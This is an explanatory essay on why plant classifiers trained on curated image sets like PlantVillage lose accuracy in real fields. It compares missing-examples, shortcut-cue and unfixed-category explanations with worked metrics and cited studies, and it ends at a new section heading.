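# Why category boundaries learned from curated images break under natural biological variation

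## How a plant classifier learns its categories and what it decides in a field

A plant classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a plant and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "maize", "pigweed" or "tomato leaf with late blight". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers set during training, not on hand-written rules about leaves or spots. The best ones correctly label more than 99% of selected photographs, but they often do far worse in fields, where plants differ by age, weather, injury and breeding.

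Classification errors matter because a person or a machine acts on the label. In *Using Transfer Learning for Image-Based Cassava Disease Detection*, Ramcharan, Baranowski and colleagues (2017) trained a model for use on phones with photographs from Tanzanian fields. Cassava is the world's third largest source of carbohydrates for people, and virus diseases threaten it. When a phone gives a farmer advice based on a wrong label, the farmer may use the wrong remedy. *Rooting out plant diseases*, a statement from Charles Darwin University in Australia, names misdiagnosis and unsuitable treatment advice as results of using models in real farm conditions. On a sprayer, the label determines whether a nozzle opens, and *Integrating Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and sparse attention* describes the recognition of leaf symptoms as part of such "see and spray" machines. Other weeding machines burn the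 plant with a laser or uproot it. A farmer can doubt a phone's advice before acting on it, but can't recover a cotton seedling that a laser has destroyed.

### From pixels to probabilities

A plant classifier learns from pictures that people have already labelled. It is easier to follow how a network processes one of those pictures when the network is small. *TinyCNN* (Ho-Lam and Nguyen, 2026) describes a network with only 193,190 adjustable numbers, or parameters, which the researchers designed to run on cheap devices.

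The program first shrinks the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer slides small filters across this grid and records where edges, textures and changes of colour occur. Networks that work this way are called convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. Four more blocks of filters combine those records into larger patterns while the grid gets coarser. The network then averages each pattern over the whole picture, which leaves 256 numbers. The last layer computes 38 scores from weighted sums of these numbers, one score for each label.

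The scores can take any value, so a formula named softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score for label $i$, the probability of that label is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a potato classifier has three labels and gives a leaf a score of 2 for late blight, 1 for early blight and 0 for healthy. Softmax turns these into 67%, 24% and 9%.

At the start of training, the parameters are random or come from a network trained on other pictures, and the model's probabilities mean little. Training compares these probabilities with the human label using a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. For a single picture, the penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label. It is 0.41 if the potato leaf has late blight and 2.41 if the leaf is healthy. An optimisation routine shifts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then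 does the same with the next batch of pictures, and usually goes through the whole collection many times.

The probabilities always add up to one over the listed labels. TinyCNN has no "none of these" label, so it divides 100% among its 38 crop labels even when the photograph shows a thistle or a boot. An output of 90% doesn't mean that nine in ten such leaves in a particular field have the disease, because training fitted that number only to the training pictures. To act, a machine also needs a rule. It can choose the label with the highest probability, or it can use a decision threshold, which is the predicted probability above which it treats a plant as a weed, for example.

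### Counting the errors

Suppose a camera passes over 1,000 plants, of which 950 are crop and 50 are weeds. The model marks 40 plants as weeds, and 30 of them are weeds. Precision, the share of its detections that are correct, is 30/40, or 75%. Recall, the share of the real weeds that it detects, is 30/50, or 60%. A sprayer using this model would put herbicide on the 10 crop plants marked as weeds and leave 20 weeds growing.

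The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} = 0.67$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot get a good F1 score by marking everything or almost nothing. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is a less strict measure. It is 97% in this example, but a program that labelled every plant as crop would reach 95% without finding any weeds. When there are many categories, researchers often average the F1 scores of all the categories with equal weight, so that a rare disease counts as much as a common one. This average is called the macro-F1.

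Object detectors also draw a box around each plant, and their usual summary score is mean average precision, or mAP. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the box a person drew. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The evaluator then varies the threshold. At a stricter threshold, the model in the example might mark only 20 plants, 18 of them weeds, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 36%. Plotting precision against recall over all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision for weeds. mAP is the mean of these areas over the categories, so 0.70 for weeds and 0.90 for crop would give 0.80. Two common variants are mAP50, which requires an overlap of at least 50%, and mAP50–95, which averages over ten overlap requirements from 50% to 95% and is therefore lower for the same detector.

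### Where the category boundary gets its position

A category boundary separates the inputs a trained model gives one label from those it gives another. An image lies on the boundary between two neighbouring labels when the model gives both labels the same score. For example, suppose each leaf is a dot on a graph, with the amount of brown on one axis and the size of the spots on the other. Healthy leaves form one cluster and blighted leaves another, and training finds a curve that passes between them.

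The penalty is calculated only from the training pictures, so two boundaries that separate those pictures equally well have the same penalty, even if they differ completely in regions with no training pictures. Which boundary the network learns depends on its design, its starting parameters and the order of the pictures. A leaf that falls in one of these empty regions still gets a label, often with high confidence.

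Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026) show in *AgriPath* that the learned boundary can be of little use in the field. They collected pictures of 16 crops and 41 diseases, labelled each as a laboratory or field picture, and trained the same networks on laboratory pictures alone, on field pictures alone, and on both together. The table gives macro-F1, as a percentage, for their two CNNs, with ResNet-50 first and ConvNeXt-Tiny second. Random guessing scored 1.9.

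| Training pictures | Tested on laboratory pictures | Tested on field pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and field | 97.2 and 97.1 | 69.9 and 74.6 |
| Laboratory only | 96.7 and 97.5 | 4.3 and 6.3 |
| Field only | 13.4 and 12.8 | 73.2 and 78.8 |

The networks in the bottom row can handle field pictures, yet they scored about 13 on clean laboratory pictures. This suggests that the problem is not simply that field pictures are harder, since these networks should then have found the laboratory pictures easy. Part of the drop may occur because some crop and disease pairs in the collection come mostly from one setting, which left the networks with few or no examples of some categories. The experiment also changes the background, light, camera and plants all at once, so it shows that a boundary can fail where examples are absent, but not which missing examples caused the failure.

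### PlantVillage and the 2016 result

Much of the research on plant disease classifiers developed around one collection of images. Hughes and Salathé (2015), in *An open access repository of images on plant health*, released more than 50,000 pictures through PlantVillage, a website where growers ask and answer questions about crop disease. They hoped outside programmers would use the pictures to build diagnostic tools for phones.

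Two technicians took most of the photographs at university research stations in the United States. They went to trial plots of crops infected with a single disease, removed leaves and laid each one on grey or black paper. They worked outdoors in both sun and cloud because a farmer using a phone would encounter both. They usually took four to seven pictures of each leaf, rotating it between shots, then cropped away much of the background and turned every picture so that the leaf tip pointed upwards. Plant pathologists diagnosed the diseases, which was easy in many cases because they had infected the crops themselves. Kelsee Baranowski, who coordinated the collecting, told Penn State that such trials also allowed the team to get enough images.

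PlantVillage is a curated image set, meaning a set of training pictures that people select or stage so that each shows a clear example of its label. It covers 14 crops and 26 diseases, in 38 combinations of crop and condition. Five of the crops appear in only one condition each. Every orange leaf has citrus greening, every squash leaf has powdery mildew, and all the blueberry, raspberry and soybean leaves are healthy. These five crops supply about a quarter of the pictures, and a model can get their condition right just by recognising the species, which inflates its accuracy.

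Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained two CNN designs on this collection in 60 configurations. They varied the share of pictures used for training and compared colour, greyscale and background-removed versions. Where they had records of which pictures showed the same leaf, they kept those pictures together so that no leaf appeared in both training and testing. The best configuration labelled 99.35% of the held-out pictures correctly. Training on only a fifth of the collection still gave 98.21%, which suggests that the pictures are very alike.

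Mohanty and colleagues then tested the network on two sets of pictures, of 121 and 119, from sources such as agricultural advisory services. They found the pictures through image search and an online library of pest photographs, and checked them by eye. Accuracy was 31.40% on one set and 31.69% on the other. Guessing among 38 labels would give 2.63%, so some of what the network had learned carried over, but it got more than two in three pictures wrong. In their April 2016 preprint, they also supplied the name of the crop, which any farmer knows, and accuracy on the 121 pictures rose to 47.93%.

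Nobody tested the model on a farm, though people often cite the 31% as a field result. Advisory services tend to publish pictures that show a disease well, so these were probably clearer cases than a farmer would meet. The two figures also come from different configurations, each the best performer on its own test set, which makes both figures a little high. With only 121 pictures, 38 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 23% to 40%. The result still establishes a large loss of accuracy under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use.

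The loss also occurs in networks newer than those of 2016. Ho-Lam and Nguyen trained MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, on PlantVillage. It scored 99.77% on PlantVillage and 28.57% on 252 pictures from PlantDoc, a collection with natural backgrounds and uneven light. In *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025), Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues reduced the task to potato leaves with three possible labels and tested on 945 pictures from Africa, Peru, a phone app and the internet. Their three CNNs reached a macro-F1 of 30% to 34%, while picking labels at random would have scored about 32% on that mix. A vision transformer, a newer design that relates distant parts of a picture to each other, reached 61% after the same training. CLIP, a general model that matches pictures to written descriptions, reached 66% with no plant-specific training.

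PlantDoc is still difficult. *A100* (2026), a model pretrained on agricultural plant images, scored 99.96% on PlantVillage but 64.89% on PlantDoc. Hilal, Sofi and Goel (2026), in *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets*, still name heavy reliance on laboratory pictures as a key bottleneck.

### Changes in the plant and changes in the picture

A field photograph can differ from a training photograph because the plant is different or because the imaging is. If someone photographs a leaf twice, three weeks apart, with the same camera, lamp and grey board in the same positions, any change in the picture is biological. If they instead keep the leaf as it is and swap the camera, move the lamp or remove the board, the change comes from the imaging. Barbedo (2017), in *Automatic Image-Based Detection and Recognition of Plant Diseases*, similarly separates imaging factors (lighting, reflections,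 camera angle, optics, image compression and busy backgrounds) from factors that change how a disease looks on the plant (genotype, leaf age, temperature and humidity). *A review of plant leaf disease identification by deep learning algorithms* also lists plant varieties and disease stages separately from light, background, shooting angle and height.

The most obvious biological change is growth stage, or how far a plant has developed from seedling to maturity. A cowpea plant flowers first and bears pods later. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* (2026) used only pictures taken from June to August so that plants from different places would be at comparable stages, which leaves a detector with few or no examples of cowpea seedlings. Plants also differ between varieties of the same crop. The cowpea breeding lines in that study flowered and set pods differently, so some lines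 contributed fewer pictures than others.

Even healthy plants change with the season. Late in the year, the older leaves of a cucumber plant yellow and die back, and *CuFormer U-Net*, a paper on cucumber disease, lists this natural ageing among the things growers can confuse with disease symptoms. Damage adds holes, tears and dead patches. To produce such damage for *BioLeaf* (2016), researchers starved caterpillars for a day and then put them on soybean leaves for another day. In maize, *Image set for deep learning* (Wiesner-Hanks, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) notes that a simple algorithm has trouble distinguishing the target disease from all the other dead tissue in a typical field.

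Symptom severity is how strongly a disease or pest shows on a plant. One potato leaf in the tests by Benabbas and colleagues had early blight, but the symptoms did not show clearly in the photograph. CLIP labelled the leaf healthy and matched it best to a description of a vibrant plant with fresh green leaves. Barbedo observes that even on a plainly sick leaf, most symptoms fade gradually into healthy tissue.

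In practice the two kinds of change happen together. After another month of growth, a crop has a fuller canopy and its leaves overlap and shade each other, so the picture is darker and more cluttered. Training sets tend to cover a narrow range of both kinds of change. *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that weed collections often come from a single location, growth stage and weed species.

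Researchers have offered three explanations for the loss of accuracy, each calling for a different remedy. The missing-examples explanation is that the training pictures left out much of the variation found in fields, so the boundary is more or less arbitrary for plants unlike those in the pictures. Mohanty and colleagues took this view and expected a larger and more varied dataset to be enough. The wrong-cues explanation is that the model relied on shortcut cues, which are features that predict the label in the training pictures but not reliably elsewhere. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022), for example, shows that eight background pixels were enough to predict 49% of PlantVillage's labels correctly. The unfixed-categories explanation is that appearance alone does not determine some labels. Two plants can look the same and belong to different categories, so a model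 could not learn where the boundary lies from any collection of photographs, however large and clean.

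## Two explanations that blame the training: missing examples and wrong cues

The missing-examples and wrong-cues explanations both assume that a photograph of a plant usually contains enough information to determine its label, and that training failed to teach the network to use it. They differ on whether the network lacked the right pictures or learned the wrong cues from the ones it had.

### Missing examples

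People who blame missing examples can point to how well networks handle pictures like those they trained on. A network that labels 99% of held-out PlantVillage leaves correctly can evidently learn to separate those categories, and the AgriPath networks trained on field pictures classified most field pictures correctly. So the method looks sound, and the range of training pictures looks too narrow. Thuseethan Selvarajah, who supervised the study behind the Charles Darwin University (CDU) statement, wants datasets that capture the variability in crop types, disease stages and environmental conditions.

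A narrow supply can hide behind a good test score. Suppose a set of pictures contains several kinds of plant. If $s_k$ is the share of kind $k$ and $a_k$ is the model's accuracy on it, the accuracy on the whole set is

$$A = \sum_k s_k a_k$$

A model that separates crop from weeds might be right on 95% of large plants but only 50% of seedlings. On a test set with 90% large plants, it would score 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 90.5%. In a field with 80% seedlings, it would score 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.50, or 59%, only because the mix of plants is different. This matters for weeding machines because growers generally want to kill weeds while they are small. If the developer publishes the 95% and the 50% separately, growers can calculate the accuracy for any mix of plants, which they can't do from the 90.5% alone.

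The formula also limits how much a change in the mix can explain. Mohanty and colleagues' network misclassified only 0.65% of held-out PlantVillage pictures, but its accuracy on pictures from the internet was 31%. If the held-out set had contained kinds of picture on which the network also averaged 31%, each percentage point of them would have lowered overall accuracy by 0.69 points, so they could have made up at most about 1% of the set. The internet pictures must therefore have been mostly of kinds that PlantVillage barely contains or lacks altogether.

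"Barely contains" and "lacks" call for different treatment. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, who trained more than 85,000 models to compare remedies, call the shortage low-data drift and the complete absence unseen data shift. For a shortage, a developer can reweight the pictures, counting each one

$$W_k = \frac{p(k)}{p_{\text{train}}(k)}$$

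times, where $p(k)$ is the share of kind $k$ in the field and $p_{\text{train}}(k)$ its share in training. Suppose 10,000 training pictures include 200 seedlings, or 2%. To imitate a field with 80% seedlings, each seedling picture counts 40 times and each picture of a large plant about 0.2 times. Mistakes on seedlings now dominate the penalty, so the boundary moves to avoid them. The developer still has only 200 seedlings, though, and the network may simply memorise them.

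If the collection has no seedlings, the formula divides by zero, and no other choice of weights would help. The training penalty is a sum over pictures, and weights only scale its terms. With no seedling term to scale, two boundaries that differ only in how they treat seedlings get the same penalty under any weights.

On this view, the variety of training images matters more than their number, but they don't have to include every kind of plant the network will be shown later. Wiles and colleagues study unseen data only where training includes at least two values of whatever varies, because a network trained on several values can learn that the difference doesn't matter. A network trained on small, medium and large plants has some chance of recognizing seedlings, while one trained only on large plants has had no examples that would teach it to ignore size.

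Lynn Sosnoskie, a weed scientist at Cornell University, has described a weeding system that kept missing common ragweed, a species absent from where the system was developed. If its training pictures came only from there, they included no ragweed, so neither reweighting them nor adding more from the same fields could have helped. But one account isn't enough to rule out other causes, such as something about ragweed that makes it hard to detect with cameras anywhere. A developer could test whether missing examples were the cause by labelling ragweed in pictures from the new fields, retraining the system and trying it there again.

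Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company that makes laser weeders, has applied the missing-examples view on a large scale. Organic Grower (2026) reports the company's claim that it trained its plant model on 150 million labelled images from more than 175 machines, working in over 100 crops across 15 countries. Brett Goodwin, its vice president of marketing, says a machine can start weeding immediately in a field or crop it has never been in. Whether that is true of a particular farm depends on how many of the images show the weeds that grow there, such as ragweed, and at which growth stages, rather than on the size of the collection.

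### Wrong cues

People who blame wrong cues argue that a network can fail on plants it has seen many times. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcut learning as following a rule that works on the usual tests but fails in harder conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed the link between shape and position.

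At least three rules fit those training pictures equally well. A network could go by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures marks shape as the right rule, though people assume it is. Training lowers the penalty using any cue that predicts the labels, and once position predicts every label correctly, learning shapes would barely lower the penalty further.

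Geirhos and colleagues collect cases of the same thing in real images. Networks that recognise cows on grass fail on cows at a beach. A network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did poorly on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. It then used how common pneumonia was at that hospital to make its predictions. They add that shortcuts don't disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. For example, most new photographs of cows will also have grass in them.

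PlantVillage contains many such cues. In *Deep Learning Diagnostics of Gray Leaf Spot in Maize*, Craze, Pillay and colleagues (2022) found that its maize leaves with gray leaf spot and northern leaf blight were photographed on grey backgrounds, while every leaf with common rust was on black. The healthy leaves filled the whole frame. A network could therefore identify both the rusted and the healthy leaves without using any disease symptoms.

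Noyan measured how well such cues predict the labels across the whole collection. Noyan reduced each of the 54,305 pictures to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides, which hold no information about disease. A random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, was trained on 80% of the reduced pictures and labelled 49.0% of the rest correctly. On handwritten digits reduced in the same way, it got 11.7% right, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

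Noyan compares the 49.0% with a chance level of 2.6%, or one in 38, which would be right only if all 38 labels were equally common. Oranges with citrus greening make up about a tenth of PlantVillage, so a program that gave every picture that label would score about 10%. The program that used only eight background pixels still scored nearly five times as high.

The result shows that the cue is available, but it is harder to show whether ordinary networks use it. When Mohanty and colleagues removed the backgrounds and trained on the leaves alone, accuracy fell by less than one point, so their networks didn't need the background to do well on PlantVillage. Noyan replies that removing the background doesn't remove the shortcut, because the camera, the light and the photographer's habits leave traces on the leaf as well. As evidence, Noyan trained the same kind of model on a single number, the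 blur of each picture, and it scored 11.7% on whole pictures and 10.0% on leaves alone. This is weak evidence, since always guessing the most common label would have done about as well. The reply is still plausible, because sunlight or cloud changes the colour of a leaf as much as the colour of the background.

Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) tested how much a network relied on the background in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*. They used PlantVillage's tomato, potato and pepper pictures, which have 15 labels, and trained the network partly on leaves with no background or a random one, to discourage it from using the original background. It scored 98.97% on the original pictures, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone. The last score is only about eight points above the 15.5% that the network would get by always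 guessing the most common label. They compared it with a chance level of 6.7%, which makes the excess look larger.

Some of that excess may come from the leaf rather than the background. Their program found the leaf by its colour, so the leaf's outline stayed visible in the "background" pictures, and brown patches of diseased tissue could have stayed too. They also don't report a background-only score for the network before the extra training, so it is unclear how much the training changed that score. There is therefore strong evidence that PlantVillage contains wrong cues a network could use, but weaker evidence that trained networks rely on them.

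### What segmentation, augmentation and domain adaptation each change

In segmentation, a program marks which pixels belong to the leaf and paints everything else a single colour before the network receives the picture. *Leaf diseases detection using deep learning methods* (2025) gives the purpose as isolating the area of interest and making the background more uniform, so that the model doesn't learn background features. Molhi and colleagues segmented their pictures with fixed colour limits. Craze and colleagues outlined the main leaf by hand in 615 field pictures and trained a second network to outline it in the rest.

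Segmentation can remove the paper, the soil and the farmer's fingers, but blur and lighting on the leaf itself remain unless someone corrects them separately. Mohanty and colleagues corrected colour casts when they segmented their leaves. Segmentation adds no new plants, so it can't help with ragweed. It can also wrongly cut off a brown leaf edge if the program identifies leaves by their green colour.

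Augmentation adds altered copies of the training pictures, each with the same label as the original. Molhi and colleagues rotated pictures by up to 25 degrees, shifted, zoomed and flipped them, and made them up to 20% brighter or darker. This addresses both missing examples and wrong cues. The copies add lighting and angles that were missing, and if every label appears in both bright and dark versions, brightness stops predicting the label. Pasting leaves onto random backgrounds likewise stops the background paper from predicting the disease.

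Rotating a picture of a mature plant does not produce a picture of a seedling, however. A generative network can redraw a picture with a different attribute, but it must learn from pictures of seedlings before it can draw convincing ones. The benefit of simple augmentation also depends on the network's earlier training. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested four standard augmentation recipes on wildlife, satellite and tumour images. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.3% for a network already trained on a large general collection, but fell from 53.9% to 51.2% for the same network trained from scratch.

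Domain adaptation changes a network's features, the numbers from which its last layer computes a label. It usually needs pictures from the new setting but no labels for them, which makes it attractive where experts are scarce. A blighted leaf on grey paper and one in a field may produce quite different features. If they do, a last layer trained only on leaves on paper has little basis for labelling the leaf in the field.

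Domain-adversarial training attacks this difference by adding another output layer, which learns to tell from the features whether a picture comes from the laboratory or the field. The feature layers train to defeat it while still helping to predict the label. They adjust themselves to lower

$$L = L_{\text{label}} - \lambda L_{\text{domain}}$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual penalty on the labelled laboratory pictures, $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the penalty for guessing the setting wrongly, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the guess gets. Because of the minus sign, the feature layers gain whenever the guess gets worse. If this works perfectly, the features no longer reveal where a picture was taken. In the notation of Wiles and colleagues, the setting $d$ and the features $z$ become independent, so that $p(d,z) = p(d)\,p(z)$.

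Other methods serve the same purpose. One, CORAL, penalises differences between the two settings in how features vary together. Another repaints pictures in the style of the other setting and keeps their labels. In the tests by Wiles and colleagues, repainting was the most consistent remedy for misleading cues.

Matching the features can go wrong when the laboratory and field images contain different mixes of plants. Suppose half the laboratory leaves are diseased but only 10% of the field leaves are. If the features match perfectly overall, half of the field leaves must fall among the diseased laboratory leaves. At most 10% of the field leaves belong there, so at least 40% are healthy leaves with features that wrongly match diseased ones. Unlabelled pictures of seedlings have a similar weakness. The network can use them to match seedlings to large plants, but the pictures don't show which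 seedlings should match the weeds.

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared plain training with 15 methods meant to cope with distribution shift, including the adversarial method and CORAL. None was consistently better than plain training across both kinds of shift studied, and the adversarial method did worse on both. The networks trained on several settings but saw no pictures from the test setting, which is a harder task than adaptation, so the result casts doubt on adaptation but doesn't settle whether it works.

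### Where the two views make different predictions

Ye and colleagues also give the two views a mathematical form. They call the arrival of unfamiliar features diversity shift, and a changed link between familiar features and labels correlation shift. The terms are still in use, for instance in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026). Let $p$ describe the training pictures and $q$ the field. For a feature $z$ with a few possible values, such as growth stage or background, and labels $y$, the two measures are

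$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{z \in S} |p(z) - q(z)|$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{z \in T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|$$

Here $S$ is the set of values that occur in only one of the two places, and $T$ is the set that occur in both. Both measures run from 0 to 1. If there are no seedlings in training but 80% of the plants in the field are seedlings, and the balance of crop and weed among large plants is the same in both, diversity shift is 0.4 and correlation shift is 0. In a second example, half the leaves are diseased, both in training and in later use. In training, 90% of the diseased leaves lie on black paper and 90% of the healthy ones on grey. In later use, diseased and healthy leaves are each split evenly between the two papers. Correlation shift is then 0.4 and diversity shift is 0.

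These measures don't match the two views exactly, because they describe how the pictures differ, which is not always why the network fails. In the earlier example, seedlings went from 10% of the plants to 80%, and accuracy fell from 90.5% to 59%. Both measures can still be 0 in that case, because seedlings occur in both places and their labels mean the same thing. If a network has relied entirely on paper colour and is then tested only on pictures with soil, the measures show pure diversity shift, although the network failed because of a wrong cue.

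Changing one thing at a time and seeing how the network responds gives better evidence. The table lists what each explanation predicts for a network trained on PlantVillage-style pictures of large plants.

| Change | Missing examples predicts | Wrong cues predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Move a rusted leaf from black paper to grey | The label stays the same, since leaf and paper are both familiar | The label often changes |
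| Add labelled seedlings on the usual paper | Field accuracy on seedlings rises | Little gain, since paper still predicts the label |
| Mask the background in training and in use | Little gain on seedlings | A large gain, unless the leaf carries the cue too |
| Sort the errors by kind of plant | Errors gather in kinds that training lacked | Familiar kinds fail too when the cue is absent |

The paper swap is the cleanest of these tests. Its result can still be blamed on missing examples, since the training set lacked rusted leaves on grey paper, and any shortcut can be described as a missing combination in this way. But recognising the wrong cue changes which images are worth adding. A modest number of rusted leaves on grey paper could stop the model from relying on paper colour, whereas ten thousand more on black paper would not help.

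Adding pictures carelessly can even create a shortcut. Noyan examined an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 labels, of which 18 had only field pictures and 28 had only laboratory pictures. A network could therefore rule out many labels just by recognising the setting. Similarly, if all the new seedling pictures show weeds, the network can learn that small plants are weeds, and a sprayer using it would spray the young crop.

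Craze and colleagues come closest to comparing the two remedies. They photographed maize in three South African provinces, where a leaf often has several diseases, and tested whether networks could detect gray leaf spot. A network trained on PlantVillage was 55.1% accurate on the field pictures, while always answering "no" would have been 54.2% accurate. The network detected only 5.2% of the leaves with gray leaf spot. A network of the same design trained on field pictures was 73.4% accurate, and 72.6% accurate with the backgrounds masked in both training and testing.

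Craze and colleagues' results don't separate the two explanations. Field pictures added 18 points and masking took one away, which seems to favour missing examples. But the field pictures also lacked the grey and black paper, so they would have helped a network that had learned wrong cues too. Craze and colleagues didn't train a network on masked PlantVillage leaves and test it on masked field leaves, which would have separated the two effects. The test pictures also came from the same collection as the field training pictures, which favours the field-trained networks.

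*Impacts of Background Removal on Convolutional Neural Networks for Plant Disease Classification* (2021) seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained networks on clean PlantVillage pictures with eight labels and tested them on cluttered ones, where the best network scored 47.3%. After they removed the clutter from the test pictures, partly by hand, the best score was 93.57%, though from a different network. The eight labels covered six crops, so recognising the crop was often enough to identify the label.

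The two results can be reconciled. The maize networks had clutter in their training pictures and could learn to cope with it, so removing it didn't help. The other networks were trained only on clean pictures, so removing clutter from the test pictures made them more like the training pictures. The large gain that followed fits the wrong-cues view, but it fits the missing-examples view just as well if pictures with cluttered backgrounds count as missing examples.

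In their potato study, Benabbas and colleagues trained each network five times on different portions of the same PlantVillage pictures, then tested it on pictures from outside the collection. One CNN's macro-F1 ranged from 14% to 48% across the five runs. We would expect such a spread if the training pictures left the boundary largely undetermined for field leaves, which is the missing-examples explanation. But two vision transformers trained on the same pictures averaged 35% and 61%, so missing examples can't fully explain the results. How a network uses the pictures it does have also matters, which is the wrong-cues explanation.

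Trying remedies until one works won't necessarily identify the cause. Jeon and colleagues compared 26 methods and found that those that helped against one kind of shift tended to help against the others, even when they were designed for only one. Misleading cues were harder for these methods to handle than unseen values or uneven shares.

Both explanations can apply to the same network. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), which includes tests on skin cancer images, reports that models learned reliable features even from heavily biased training data, but used the misleading ones whenever the test images contained them. Unfamiliar images sometimes made the models rely less on the misleading features. A plant network may therefore have learned the features of rust and still use the paper behind the leaf as its cue when that paper is present. In a field,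 without the paper, it would have to rely on the rust features, on leaves that differ from those in its training images.

In their measures, Ye and colleagues also assume that training pictures and field pictures follow the same labelling rule, and that the features that decide the label are observable in both. More pictures and better cues can help only where both conditions hold.

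## The explanation that blames the categories: labels that appearance does not fix

The unfixed-categories explanation starts from cases in which farmers define a label by the cause of a problem or by their own purposes. A maize plant is a weed if the farmer sowed a different crop, so the labelling rule can change from one field to the next. A cassava plant can also carry a virus that its leaves don't show.

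Suppose $p(y \mid x)$ is the share of plants with appearance $x$ that belong to category $y$. A model that receives only the picture can do no better than choose the commonest category for each appearance, which leaves an error rate of

$$E_{\min} = \sum_x p(x)\left(1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)\right)$$

Statisticians call this the Bayes error. If 70% of a group of identical-looking maize seedlings are crop and 30% are weeds, the best guess is "crop" every time, and it is wrong for 30% of them. A million more pictures would only make the estimate of that 70% more exact. Better training can bring a model's error down towards $E_{\min}$, but lowering $E_{\min}$ requires different categories or more information.

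### Last year's crop as this year's weed

The Weed Science Society of America (WSSA, 2016) defines a weed as a plant that costs people money, damages the environment, harms the health of people or animals, or is "undesirable where it is growing". These criteria all concern the plant's effects or people's wishes, not its appearance.

The clearest cases are volunteers, plants that sprout from seed left behind by an earlier harvest. University of Minnesota Extension's *When corn becomes a weed* describes maize (corn) coming up among soybeans, where it attracts corn rootworm and cuts the soybean yield by 10% to 50%. For soybeans coming up in maize, *Corn Yield Loss Due to Volunteer Soybean* puts the greatest loss at about 56% of the maize yield. Three or four soybean plants per square metre were enough to cause a 10% loss, similar to the damage from low densities of velvetleaf and redroot pigweed,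 two ordinary weeds.

A sprayer trained in soybean fields to classify maize as a weed would therefore destroy the crop in a maize field. Adding pictures from maize fields to the training data would put the same plant under both labels. If a picture is a close-up that shows none of the surrounding crop, the network can again do no better than predict the more common label.

An easy partial remedy is to train the network to name the species and let the farmer say which species to kill. Segreto, Negri and colleagues (2025), in *A Leaf-Level Dataset for Soybean—Cotton Detection and Segmentation*, labelled 7,221 soybean leaves and 5,190 cotton leaves in 640 pictures from a Brazilian farm. They used only the names of the two crops, either of which can be the volunteer, and left other plants unlabelled. Their best detector reached an mAP50 of 0.862, though it was tested on pictures from the same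 farm as its training pictures.

Even a plant's species and the field it grows in may not explain why it is unwanted. Volunteer cotton can shelter the boll weevil, an insect that attacks cotton, and Segreto and colleagues note that some regions legally require farmers to remove these plants. In *Computer Vision for Volunteer Cotton Detection in a Corn Field*, Yadav, Thomasson and colleagues (2022) wanted to find them because people scouting on foot check the field edges and miss many in the middle. A cotton plant in that maize field is a target largely because the weevils it shelters could damage cotton elsewhere.

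Carbon Robotics now lets the farmer define what counts as a weed. In *Carbon Robotics partners with iMerit to power instant in-field AI customization*, Oitzman (2026) reports that the farmer tags a few thumbnails from the field as "crop" or "weed" on an iPad, and the laser weeder compares each plant it passes with those examples. Alex Sergeev, the company's chief technology officer, contrasts this with a model that outputs a confidence score for whether something is a weed. The weeder can target a species in one part of the farm and spare it in another. Carbon Robotics' *Carbon AI* says two or three photos are enough and quotes satisfied growers, but gives no error rates.

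None of this helps much when the volunteer and the crop are the same species. A volunteer between the rows is easy to pick out, but one within the row may look just like the plants the farmer sowed. South Dakota State University Extension reports that volunteer maize reduced yields by 0% to 13% in maize fields and 0% to 54% in soybean.

Density can also affect whether a plant counts as a weed. Kansas State University's *Plan now for volunteer corn control in soybeans* acknowledges that it is debatable whether volunteer maize is truly a weed. It cites soybean losses of 8% to 9% at about one maize plant per square metre and 71% at roughly ten times that density. If a weed is a plant that causes economic loss, the status of one maize plant depends partly on how many others are around it, which a close-up can't show.

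### Infected, infectious or visibly sick

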